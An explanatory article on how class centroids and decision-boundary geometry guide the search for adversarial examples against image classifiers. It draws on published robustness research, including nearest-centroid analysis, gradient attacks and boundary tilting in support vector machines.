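# Using class centroids to guide the search for adversarial examples

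## Adversarial examples, class centroids and the search for the nearest misclassified input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although its true label has not changed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs by amounts that people could hardly see and got AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to label a whole set of them "ostrich". A class centroid, or class mean, is the average of all training examples of one class.

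Class centroids can guide a search for adversarial examples because they mark roughly where the other classes lie. Suppose an attacker, usually a researcher testing a model, wants the smallest change to an image of a dog that makes the classifier label it as something else. The image can be changed along thousands of dimensions, and the average of the cat images gives the attacker a direction to try. How well that direction works depends on where the classifier's boundaries lie and how each class is spread around its average.

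### Classifiers, perturbations and distance

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. It receives an image as a list of numbers, usually between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for grayscale images and three for color. This list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. The space has 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small color images in ten classes, and 150,528 for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, at the usual image size. A neural network computes a score for each class and returns the label with the highest score. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their scores tie for the highest.

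A perturbation, δ, is the list of changes that turns the input x into x + δ. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, describe it as an arrow that starts at the original image and has to reach past the decision boundary. The arrow's length depends on which norm is used to measure it. If a three-pixel image, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), is changed to (0.3, 0.5, 0.7), the perturbation is (0.1, 0, −0.2). Its ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, √(0.1² + 0² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, 0.2. Changing all three pixels by 0.13 would give almost the same ℓ2 norm, about 0.23, but an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.13.

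The ℓ∞ distance ignores how many pixels change, so even a tiny ℓ∞ limit allows a large total change in a large image. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, while the usual ℓ2 limit for these images is 0.5. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no such distance perfectly matches human perception. The search also uses a small distance as a substitute for checking that the true label stays the same, but a small change sometimes alters the label. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, attacked classifiers of handwritten digits and noticed that some of their altered 4s had closed at the top, so a person might well read them as 9s.

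Image classifiers are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a standard CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% once an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The main defense is adversarial training, in which developers also train the network on adversarial examples. It makes networks more robust but lowers their accuracy on unaltered images, and they still do much worse under attack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that 98 defended CIFAR-10 models had a mean accuracy under attack of 53.44% at the same limit, with 75.28% for the most robust. On ImageNet, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four strong adversarially trained models. At a limit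 of 4/255, the best model's accuracy falls from 79.7% to 62.3% and the weakest's from 71.0% to 42.2%.

### Any error within a budget, or the closest error

The word "attack" covers two different computations. In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker sets a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attack may make, and looks for any error inside it:

maximize L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's confidence in y shrinks. The alternative is to drop the budget and look for the minimum-norm adversarial example, the one closest to the original input under the stated distance:

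minimize ‖δ‖ subject to the label of x + δ differing from y

It is harder to find the nearest misclassified input than an arbitrary one. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, gives two reasons. The attacker has to cause a misclassification while also minimizing the perturbation, and the misclassification constraint is not differentiable, because the predicted label changes abruptly and provides no gradient to follow. Szegedy and colleagues had already replaced this constraint with a penalty in 2013. They minimized c‖δ‖, where δ is the perturbation, plus a loss for the label they wanted, and searched for a value of c that barely produced the misclassification.

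Finding the nearest misclassified input is harder than searching within a fixed budget, but its distance from the original input determines whether an adversarial example exists within any budget ε. This matters when people compare defenses. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in an ℓ2 ranking when the budget differed from the customary one.

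An adversarial example may exist even if either search fails to find it. If an attack finds an error at distance 0.4, a better attack might find one at 0.1. The distance an attack reports is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. If centroids guide the search in the wrong direction, the model will look more robust than it is, and nothing in the results will show the mistake.

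An attacker who would accept any wrong label may still do better by aiming for a specific one, called the target class. Carlini and Wagner's thorough version attacks every wrong class and keeps the easiest. This is practical with ten classes, but on ImageNet they used only a random sample of 100 targets. In some runs, Scionis and colleagues target the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, and they count any misclassification they find along the way.

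### Searching with gradients

The direction of a perturbation affects classification much more than its size. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, about half of the digits were still classified correctly after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made them hardly readable. Adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

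The usual way to find a good direction is to compute it from the network itself. Projected gradient descent, the standard method, starts at a random point within the budget around x. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for every pixel at once, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then moves each pixel by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss. If the result has left the budget, the method projects it back to the nearest permitted point, which under ℓ∞ means clipping each pixel's change to at most ε. Then it repeats. In symbols, with Π for the projection, each step is

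xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) )

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for using this method as the standard test. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their experiments don't rule out a rare point with a much higher loss, so researchers now combine several attacks with many restarts. Newer variants of the method search for the closest misclassified input by shrinking the budget after each success and widening it after each failure.

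Centroid methods have to compete with gradient-based attacks. A gradient is computed from the model at the current point, whereas a centroid of raw images is a fixed summary of the data, computed without the model. Where gradients are available, centroids therefore have to save computation or provide long-range information. A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a point, while a centroid may lie far away. The amount of computation is not trivial, since the largest attack combinations that Scionis and colleagues built may use 12,000 forward and backward passes through the network for one image.

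### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the whole model, including its parameters and gradients. An attacker with label-only access (also called "hard-label" or "decision-based") can submit inputs and see only the predicted label for each. In an intermediate case, the model also returns scores. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) notes that researchers regard label-only attacks as the most practical threat, because deployed applications typically return only a label.

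Projected gradient descent cannot run directly on a model that returns only labels, so the search direction has to come from elsewhere. A class centroid is an obvious candidate, but computing one requires data. Papers differ on how much access to the model and the training set they assume. Sitawarin and Wagner assume the attacker has access to both. *GuidedRay* (2026), a label-only attack, assumes no access to the training data but allows the attacker one or more sample images that the model already assigns to the target class. The average of a few such images is a rough substitute for the true centroid.

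### Centroids and the boundary between them

To compute a centroid, add up the examples of the class and divide by their number:

μ_c = (1/n_c) Σ xᵢ, summing over the n_c training examples of class c

Suppose class A has three training images of three pixels each: (0.1, 0.2, 0.9), (0.3, 0.2, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.8). Averaging them pixel by pixel gives the class centroid, μ_A = (0.2, 0.3, 0.8). Suppose a second class, B, has the centroid μ_B = (0.8, 0.3, 0.2).

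The nearest-centroid classifier gives an input the label of the closest class centroid. It switches between A and B at the points equally far from both, where ‖x − μ_A‖² = ‖x − μ_B‖². When one multiplies this out, the ‖x‖² terms cancel and leave

(μ_B − μ_A) · x = (‖μ_B‖² − ‖μ_A‖²) / 2

This equation is linear in x, so the boundary is flat. It is the bisecting hyperplane, halfway between the two centroids and at right angles to the line that joins them. With the numbers above, the label is A if the first pixel is darker than the third and B if it is brighter.

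Text classification has long used the same nearest-centroid rule, under the name Rocchio classification. Stanford NLP's *Rocchio classification* warns that the rule works only when the classes are roughly spheres of similar size. For example, when a country changes its name, as Burma did to Myanmar, the documents from before and after the change may form two separate clusters, which a single average represents badly. A neural network is also not a nearest-centroid classifier, so its boundary may be far from the bisecting hyperplane, and the hyperplane is only a guess at where to search.

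The centroid direction, μ_B − x, is easy to confuse with the mean-difference direction, μ_B − μ_A. The centroid direction runs from a particular input to another class's centroid. The mean-difference direction runs from the centroid of the input's own class to the other centroid, so it is the same for every input of the class. For the input x = (0.3, 0.7, 0.7), which belongs to class A, the centroid direction is (0.5, −0.4, −0.5) and the mean-difference direction is (0.6, 0, −0.6), about 30 degrees apart. The input reaches the bisecting hyperplane after a distance of 0.32 along the centroid direction and 0.28 along the mean-difference direction. The centroid path is longer because it also darkens the second pixel, which has no effect on the label because the two centroids have the same value there.

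### Centroids of features

Everything so far used raw pixels, but averaging thousands of photographs of dogs in different poses produces a blur. An alternative is to average numbers that a network computes from each image. A convolutional image classifier passes the image through many layers that extract patterns, and the final layer turns the result into class scores. The numbers in an inner layer, here usually the last one before the scores, are the image's features, φ(x). A feature centroid is the average of φ(x) over the training examples of a class.

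Feature space suits centroids better than pixel space in one respect. The final layer normally computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the boundary between any two classes is flat in feature space, however curved it is in pixel space. Szegedy and colleagues also found that images with high values along a random direction in feature space look as similar to each other as images with high values of a single feature. They concluded that the space as a whole carries meaning more than individual features do, which gives some support for working with averages and directions in that space.

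The drawback is that an attacker can change features only by changing pixels. Moving φ(x + δ) toward a chosen point generally requires gradients through the network, which again means white-box access. There may be no image within the budget whose features match that point. The budget applies to pixels, and a short step in feature space may require a large change in pixels.

### Three uses in a search

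An attacker can choose the target class by measuring the distance from the input to the centroid of every other class and picking the nearest. This takes one distance calculation per class, while the more thorough method runs a full attack on each class. Sitawarin and Wagner choose the target this way in their gradient-based attack on nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label an input by a vote among the training examples closest to it. After that, their attack works with individual training images. A white-box attacker could instead rank the classes by the model's own scores, so centroids are most useful for choosing a target when the scores are hidden.

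A centroid can also supply a search direction. The attacker moves the input toward another class's centroid, or along the difference between the two class means, until the predicted label changes, then uses binary search to locate the decision boundary. This requires access only to the model's labels. The simplest example is Sitawarin and Wagner's "mean attack", which moves the input straight toward the nearest mean of another class. The resulting point can be the final adversarial example or the start of a finer search.

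Finally, a centroid can define the objective of the search or the region searched. In the first case, the attacker replaces the usual loss with the distance between the features of x + δ and the target class's feature centroid, then adjusts δ within the budget to minimize that distance. In the second, the attacker searches only a limited region, such as the neighborhood of a centroid or the directions between centroids. This saves effort only if the region contains good adversarial examples.

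## Distances and directions when classes differ only in their means

Centroid geometry is exact in one simple statistical model, where all classes are equally common and each input is its class's mean plus independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with the same standard deviation, σ, in every dimension. Each class forms a round cloud, and the clouds differ only in their centers. The model shows how much effort a centroid-guided search can waste even when the classes differ only in their centroids, although real photographs do not look like an average image covered in static.

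In this model, the most accurate classifier picks the class under which the input is most likely. The log-likelihood is a constant shared by all classes minus ‖x − μ_k‖²/(2σ²), so the most likely class is the one with the nearest centroid. The boundary between two classes is therefore the bisecting hyperplane. Palamara (2019), in *Statistical Machine Learning*, derives the nearest-centroid rule as a special case of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that fits Gaussians of one common shape to all classes.

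If class i is more common than class j, the best boundary shifts toward μ_j by σ² ln(p_i/p_j) / ‖μ_j − μ_i‖, where p_i and p_j are the shares of the two classes. If the centroids are 6σ apart and class i is nine times as common as class j, the shift is about 0.37σ. The boundary stays perpendicular to the line between the centroids, so the best direction for an attack does not change.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) proved in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that, with two equally common classes and ℓ2 perturbations, the bisecting hyperplane also minimizes the error rate under attack. Pydi and Jog (2019) show in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* that this stops being true once the budget exceeds half the distance between the means, because a classifier that gives every input the same label then does better. With centroids 6σ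 apart, the nearest-centroid classifier gets 0.13% of unaltered inputs wrong. Its error rate rises to 2.3% at a budget of σ, 16% at 2σ and 50% at 3σ.

### The shortest path and the walk toward the other centroid

Take an input x of class i that lies closer to μ_i than to μ_j, and write its lead as

g(x) = ‖x − μ_j‖² − ‖x − μ_i‖²

The lead is zero on the bisecting hyperplane. When an attacker adds a perturbation δ, the squared terms in x and δ cancel, and the lead falls by 2(μ_j − μ_i) · δ. The attacker needs this to equal g(x). For a δ of given length, the product is largest when δ points the same way as μ_j − μ_i, so the shortest path runs along the mean-difference direction. Its length is

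r = (‖x − μ_j‖² − ‖x − μ_i‖²) / (2‖μ_j − μ_i‖)

The two classes tie at exactly this distance, and any further step changes the label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the same projection to attack neural networks. It approximates the network by a linear classifier at the current point, moves to that classifier's boundary, and repeats until the label changes. It lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the network's boundary. On a nearest-centroid classifier, the gradient it follows is parallel to the difference between the class means. Centroids would therefore add nothing for an attacker with white-box access here, but an attacker without gradients could use them to get the same direction from the data.

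Only the length of the shortest path varies from one input of the class to another. If Δ is the distance between the centroids divided by σ, then the average distance to the boundary, in units of σ, is

√(2/π) · exp(−Δ²/8) + (Δ/2) · (1 − 2Φ(−Δ/2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, derived this formula and showed that it quickly approaches Δ/2. At Δ = 2 it gives 1.17, and at Δ = 6 it gives 3.001. The small excess over Δ/2 comes from inputs that start on the wrong side of the boundary, because their distance also counts as positive.

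Suppose the attacker instead moves the input straight toward μ_j, at an angle φ to the mean-difference direction. Each unit of movement brings the input only cos φ closer to the hyperplane, so the distance to reach it is r / cos φ.

For example, put μ_i at (0, 0) and μ_j at (6, 0), and let x be a point of class i at (0, 8), displaced from its own centroid at right angles to the line between the centroids. The squared distances from x to the centroids are 64 and 100, so r = (100 − 64)/12 = 3, and the shortest path to the hyperplane ends at (3, 8). The centroid direction is (6, −8), for which cos φ = 6/10, so a path in that direction reaches the hyperplane at (3, 4) after a distance of 3/0.6 = 5. The 4 units it moves downward have no effect on the label.

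Moving straight toward the other centroid wastes much more distance in high dimensions. Noise in d dimensions puts a typical input about σ√d away from its own centroid, almost entirely at right angles to the line between the centroids. With the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image and centroids 6σ apart, a typical input lies 55.4σ from its own centroid and 55.7σ from the other one. The shortest path to the boundary is still about 3σ, but moving toward the other centroid takes about 28σ to reach it, because most of the movement removes the input's own noise. That is still much shorter than the 166σ or so typically needed in a random direction, which also leads away from the boundary half the time.

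An attacker who also knows the input's own class centroid should therefore use the mean-difference direction. But both centroids are averages of a limited number of examples, so noise makes the estimated direction differ from the true one. In the same 3,072-dimensional setting, the resulting path is about six times as long as the shortest path with five examples per class, about twice as long with 50, and only 2% longer with 5,000.

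### The nearest centroid and the nearest boundary

With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own bisecting hyperplane, and the nearest error lies just beyond the closest one. To find it, the attacker computes r for every wrong class and takes the minimum. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the same situation for linear classifiers in general, where the region of one label is a polyhedron and the nearest error is across its closest face.

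Sitawarin and Wagner choose the target class whose centroid is nearest to the input, but another class may have a nearer boundary. This can happen even on a line. Let x be at 0, its own centroid at −1, and two other centroids at −3 and 3.5. The nearest wrong centroid is the one at −3. The boundary with that class is halfway between −1 and −3, at −2, so it is 2 away from x. The boundary with the other class is halfway between −1 and 3.5, so it is only 1.25 away.

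Rearranging the formula for r shows why:

‖x − μ_j‖² = ‖x − μ_i‖² + 2r‖μ_j − μ_i‖

Picking the nearest centroid minimizes the product of r and the distance between the two centroids, so the shortcut favors classes whose centroids lie close to the input's own centroid. In the example, the products are 2 × 2 = 4 for the class at −3 and 1.25 × 4.5 ≈ 5.6 for the class at 3.5, so the shortcut wrongly picks the class at −3, even though r is smaller for the class at 3.5. The correct calculation takes hardly more computation, since the attacker needs to compute the distances between centroids only once.

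The two rankings agree when all the other centroids are equally far from the centroid of the input's class. Pang and colleagues showed that equal spacing is the most robust arrangement when the means must lie within a fixed distance of a common center. Three means then form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.

When an attacker wants a particular target class, r is only a lower bound on the distance the input must move. Suppose three classes have centroids at 0, 4 and 10 on a line, and the input starts at 0. The bisecting hyperplane between the first and last classes is at 5, but an input at 5 is closest to the centroid at 4. The input has to move past 7 to be closest to the centroid at 10.

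### When the budget limits each pixel

Since the ℓ∞ norm ignores how many pixels change, the best perturbation changes all of them by the same amount t, upward where μ_j is brighter than μ_i and downward where it is darker. Its direction is sign(μ_j − μ_i). This step reduces the lead by 2t‖μ_j − μ_i‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute differences, so the ℓ∞ distance to the hyperplane is

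r∞ = r · ‖μ_j − μ_i‖₂ / ‖μ_j − μ_i‖₁

For the earlier three-pixel input (0.3, 0.7, 0.7), with centroids (0.2, 0.3, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3, 0.2), r is 0.28 and r∞ is 0.2. Brightening the first pixel by 0.2 and darkening the third by 0.2 gives (0.5, 0.7, 0.5), which is equally far from both centroids. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses one formula for all the common norms, dividing the lead by twice the dual norm of the centroid difference. The dual norm is ℓ2 for ℓ2 perturbations and ℓ1 for ℓ∞ perturbations.

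The conversion factor depends on how the difference between the centroids is spread over the image. If the difference is spread evenly over 3,072 values, the factor is about 1/55, so an ℓ2 distance of 1 becomes a change of 4.6/255 per value, well within the usual limit of 8/255. If the centroids differ in only one value, the factor is 1 and the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances are equal.

Because this factor differs between pairs of classes, the nearest class can change with the norm. Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2021), in *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing*, give a two-dimensional example with means at (0, 0), (2.5, 0.25) and (−1.75, −2.25). For an input at the first mean, the distances to the two boundaries of the nearest-centroid classifier are:

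| Other class's mean | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0.25) | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| (−1.75, −2.25) | 1.43 | 1.02 |

The second class is closer under ℓ2 and the third is closer under ℓ∞. The third class's mean differs from the first's in both coordinates, so an ℓ∞ perturbation can move toward it by changing both coordinates by the maximum allowed amount. The second class's mean differs from the first's almost entirely in one coordinate.

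For noisy inputs, Puranik and colleagues rank the classes by how much ℓ2 distance to the boundary remains after an ℓ∞ attack has used its whole budget ε. For the nearest-centroid classifier, the class to attack is the one that minimizes

‖m‖₂ − ε‖m‖₁ / ‖m‖₂, where m = (μ_i − μ_j)/2

With the three means above, the choice switches from the second class to the third at a budget of about 0.55. This ranking applies to an attacker who knows the true class but not the noise in the input. An attacker who sees the input can try the sign direction for each wrong class and check whether any changes the label. If none does within the budget, no permitted perturbation will.

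Dobriban and colleagues' result that the bisecting hyperplane is also the most robust boundary does not hold for ℓ∞ attacks. Puranik and colleagues consider two classes in ten dimensions with means μ and −μ, where μ has one coordinate of 2 and nine of 0.5, and σ is 0.5. An attacker with a budget of ε = 1 can reverse the small coordinates, which makes the nearest-centroid classifier get about 58% of inputs wrong. A classifier that uses only the large coordinate gets 2.3% wrong. In general, the most robust linear rule shrinks every coordinate of μ by ε and drops those smaller than ε, as Dobriban and colleagues also found. Developers who train against ℓ∞ attacks therefore have good reason to move the boundary away from the bisecting hyperplane, even when the classes fit the model perfectly.

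Both distance formulas also allow pixel values outside the permitted range. If a pixel that should become darker is already black, other pixels have to change more, and the true distance is longer. The effect was modest in Voráček and Hein's experiments on MNIST. Their average lower bound on the ℓ2 distance to the nearest error was 1.86 without the pixel limits and 1.96 with them, and the exact value was 1.99.

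### A bound for linear classifiers on any two classes

The distance between class means also limits robustness without the Gaussian model. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, consider a linear classifier, which decides between two classes by the sign of w · x + b. They assume only that every input lies within some distance M of the origin and that b is not so large that all inputs get the same label. Let ρ be the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary and R the classifier's error rate. If the classes are equally common and b = 0, then

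ρ ≤ ½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ + 2MR

For class shares p₁ and p₂ and any permitted b, the bound is ‖p₁μ₁ − p₂μ₂‖ + M(|p₁ − p₂| + 4R).

The proof is short when the classifier makes no errors and the classes are equally common. The distance from x to the boundary is |w · x + b|/‖w‖. Since w · x + b is positive throughout the first class and negative throughout the second, the average distance is w · (μ₁ − μ₂)/(2‖w‖). This is at most half the distance between the means, with equality when w is parallel to μ₁ − μ₂. The term with R accounts for misclassified inputs.

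So if two classes have nearly the same mean, any accurate linear classifier is fragile, however it was trained. The same calculation shows that, when the classes are equally common, a search along the mean-difference direction crosses the boundary of any error-free linear classifier after an average of exactly half the distance between the means. If w points in another direction, there is a shorter path, but the average distance along this one stays the same.

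Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the bound with small images that contain either one vertical or one horizontal line. Images with vertical lines are also brighter overall, by an amount a person would hardly notice. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but only by using brightness, because the class means differ in nothing else. A tiny change in brightness is therefore enough to make it misclassify an image. In the four-pixel version, a quadratic classifier can detect the line's orientation because it uses products of pairs of pixels. An attacker then has to change an image by about 0.71 on average, however small the difference in brightness between the classes.

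Their bound for quadratic classifiers replaces the means with second moments, the average products of each pair of pixel values. Two classes may differ in these even if their means coincide. For inputs of length at most 1, the bound is

ρ ≤ 2√(K(N + 2R))

Here N is the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the difference between the two classes' second-moment matrices, each weighted by its class's share. K is the maximum factor by which the classifier's largest positive and largest negative eigenvalues may differ in size.

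Fawzi and colleagues compared these bounds with support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on two pairs of image classes. They scaled all images to length 1 and set K = 1.

| | Digits 4 and 5 (MNIST) | Airplanes and automobiles (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, average distance | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Linear bound without error terms | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Quadratic classifier, average distance | 0.19 | 0.03 |
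| Quadratic bound without error terms | 1.4 | 0.87 |
| Average distance to the nearest image of the other class | 0.72 | 0.39 |

The linear classifiers were about as fragile as expected from the class means. The theorem's guarantee is weaker than the table's linear bounds, because these classifiers made errors on 4.8% and 14.5% of the training images, which could add 0.19 and 0.58 to those bounds. The quadratic bound is too loose to predict much. On the CIFAR-10 pair, it would allow an average distance of 0.87, but the quadratic classifier was slightly less robust than the linear one.

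### Assumptions behind the distances

The formulas for r and r∞ treat each class as one compact group around its mean. Voráček and Hein's classifiers instead use many learned reference points per class. With 400 points per class, they reached 97.3% accuracy on MNIST, but an earlier model of this kind with 128 points per class reached only 48.6% on CIFAR-10. Even with many reference points, raw pixel distances are a poor guide to what a photograph shows.

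The formulas also require every class to have the same round spread. Pang and colleagues consider this unlikely for raw images and train a network to produce features that fit the model better. Palamara explains that if all classes share the same elongated shape, rescaling the data to make that shape round makes the nearest-centroid rule optimal again. But the budget limits distances in pixel space, not in the rescaled space, and the boundary in pixel space is generally no longer perpendicular to the line between the class means.

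Finally, the attacker has to assume that the trained model's boundary lies close to the bisecting hyperplane. If it does not, r is the distance to the wrong surface and may be larger or smaller than the true minimum distance. The attacker can check this only by running the model on the altered input.

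## How trained decision boundaries tilt away from the line between class means

A trained boundary is often far from the bisecting hyperplane, because training rewards a classifier for using any reliable difference between the classes, however small. If a quantity hardly varies within each class, even a slight difference in its average separates the classes well. A classifier that relies on such a quantity has a boundary close to the data, in a direction along which the class means differ only slightly.

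### Classes with unequal spread

Take two equally common Gaussian classes again, but let their shared spread differ from one direction to another. The covariance matrix Σ records how much the inputs of a class vary in each direction. Apart from a shared constant, the log-likelihood of class k is now −½(x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_k), so a given distance counts for more in a direction where the class varies little. The terms quadratic in x cancel as before, and the best boundary is still flat and still passes through the midpoint between the means. Its normal, the direction at right angles to it, is

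w = Σ⁻¹(μ_j − μ_i)

The shortest path to the boundary runs along its normal vector, w. If the variance within each class is the same in every direction, w is parallel to the difference between the class means. Otherwise, multiplying that difference by the inverse covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹, turns w toward the directions of low variance.

Suppose each input has two measurements with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, so that Σ = diag(1, 0.01), and the class means differ by (2, 0.2). The means are two standard deviations apart in each measurement, so the measurements are equally informative. But w = (2, 20) points almost entirely along the second measurement. From a class mean, the boundary is about 0.20 away by the shortest path and about 1.0 away along the mean-difference direction.

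This tilt makes the classifier more accurate on unaltered inputs. It misclassifies 7.9% of them, compared with 15.6% for the nearest-centroid classifier. But under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.2, its error rate rises to 50%, while the nearest-centroid classifier's rises only to 21%.

An attacker could in principle compute w from data alone by estimating Σ along with the means. But for CIFAR-10 images, Σ has about 4.7 million distinct entries, and inverting the estimate magnifies its errors in the low-variance directions, which matter most here.

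### Mirror images and the deviation angle

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) measures a linear classifier's vulnerability by the deviation angle, δ, between its weight vector and the mean-difference direction.

Tanay and Griffin start from a strict test of whether a classifier has adversarial examples. The test moves an image straight to the boundary and then the same distance beyond it, producing a mirror image with the opposite score. If this reflection turns each class exactly into the other, the classifier has no adversarial examples, because crossing the boundary changes what the image shows. They constructed such a case with images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned to ignore the left half, so its mirror images swap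 black and white.

Real classes fail this test, so Tanay and Griffin use the class means to measure by how much. If μ_i′ is the mirror image of μ_i, the adversarial strength is

s = arctan( ‖μ_j − μ_i′‖ / ‖μ_i − μ_i′‖ )

The strength is zero only when the boundary is the bisecting hyperplane, which reflects one mean onto the other. It approaches a right angle as the boundary approaches μ_i. When the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means, and the means are a distance D apart, μ_i′ lies D cos δ from μ_i and D sin δ from μ_j. The ratio of the second distance to the first is tan δ, so the strength is δ. If the boundary lies closer to one mean, that mean's class has the stronger adversarial examples.

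A path to the boundary along the mean-difference direction is 1/cos δ times as long as the shortest path, where δ is the deviation angle, as with the walk toward the other centroid. For a flat boundary, this factor is the same whether the search starts from the class mean or from any other input in the class. It is 2 at 60 degrees and about 10 at 84 degrees. In the example with two measurements, δ is 79 degrees and the factor is about 5.

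### Tilting at almost no cost in accuracy

A boundary can also tilt without any gain in accuracy. If the data do not vary in some direction, rotating the weight vector toward that direction changes no labels, however close the boundary comes to the data. If the data vary slightly in that direction, a few labels change. Tanay and Griffin give an example with normally distributed data whose variance is 1 in one direction and 10⁻⁶ in another. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle toward the low-variance direction changes only 0.2% of the labels. If the class means differ only in the high-variance direction, this tilt reduces the distance from a class mean to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

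Tanay and Griffin divide adversarial examples into three types, according to what the tilt achieves:

- Type 0 affects the nearest-centroid classifier itself, because the two classes are not mirror images of each other.
- Type 1 affects classifiers that tilt no further than the most accurate linear classifier. They suffer from stronger adversarial examples, but the tilt may improve accuracy.
- Type 2 affects classifiers that tilt further than that. Some other linear classifier is then at least as accurate and has a smaller deviation angle.

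A large angle therefore doesn't prove that training went wrong. The boundary in the two-measurement example is the best possible one, so its adversarial examples are type 1 despite the angle of 79 degrees.

### Support vector machines on 3s and 7s

Tanay and Griffin measured the deviation angle of linear support vector machines that distinguish the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST. They varied the regularization, a penalty on large weights that limits how closely a classifier fits its training data. In a support vector machine, a small value of the parameter C means strong regularization.

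The weight vector of a linear support vector machine is a weighted sum of training images, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other, and no image can have a weight above C. When C is small enough, every image gets the maximum weight. If both classes have the same number of images, the sum is then proportional to the difference between the class means, so strong regularization turns the machine into a nearest-centroid classifier.

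As C rose from 10⁻⁵ to 10, the deviation angle rose from 0.048 to 0.92 of a right angle. At first, the weight vector looked like the average 3 minus the average 7. It then picked up other smooth patterns, and finally looked like random noise as the classifier began to rely on low-variance directions.

Test error was lowest at C = 10⁻², in the middle of the range. For larger values, training error approached zero while test error increased, the usual sign of overfitting. Since the angle grew almost linearly with the logarithm of C, it should have been about 45° for the most accurate of these classifiers. An attacker moving in the mean-difference direction would then need to go roughly 1.4 times as far as on the shortest path.

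The angle grew further when Tanay and Griffin preprocessed the images. They tried the standard methods of pixelwise normalization, which rescales each pixel separately, and PCA whitening, which rescales the data to have the same variance in every direction. Both amplify directions in which the original images hardly vary. Because the regularization then limits weights in the rescaled space, it no longer keeps the boundary away from the data in pixel space.

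| Classifier of 3s and 7s | Deviation angle (share of a right angle) | Mean-difference path relative to the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest regularization | 0.048 | 1.003 |
| Weakest regularization | 0.92 | 8 |
| Pixelwise normalization | 0.95 | about 13 |
| PCA whitening | 1.00 | over 100 |

Both preprocessed classifiers were slightly more accurate than the others, with test errors of 1.2% and 1.5%. After whitening, a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to alter the label, because the classifier relied on rounding errors in directions that should have had no variance. So an attacker cannot assume that centroids will be a good guide to a model's boundary just because the model is accurate on new images.

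A variation on the black-and-white images shows how overfitting tilts the boundary. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which nobody could classify better than by guessing. With regularization, the classifier misclassified some of these images, and its boundary tilted by 0.032 of a right angle. Without regularization, it classified every training image correctly by fitting accidental patterns in the noise, and the tilt rose to 0.97 of a right angle.

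### Whether deep networks tilt because they overfit

The perturbations that fooled the overfitted machines were faint and finely detailed, like those that fool deep networks. Tanay and Griffin therefore conjectured that overfitting also makes deep networks vulnerable, through a nonlinear form of boundary tilting. A deep network's boundary is curved, so it has no single deviation angle, but its normal at any point can still be compared with the mean-difference direction.

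The conjecture is that boundaries tilt toward low-variance directions and that they do so because the network has fitted noise. A boundary may instead tilt because those directions carry real information about the class, as the second measurement did in the Gaussian example. Later experiments are evidence mainly against overfitting as the cause, rather than against the tilt itself.

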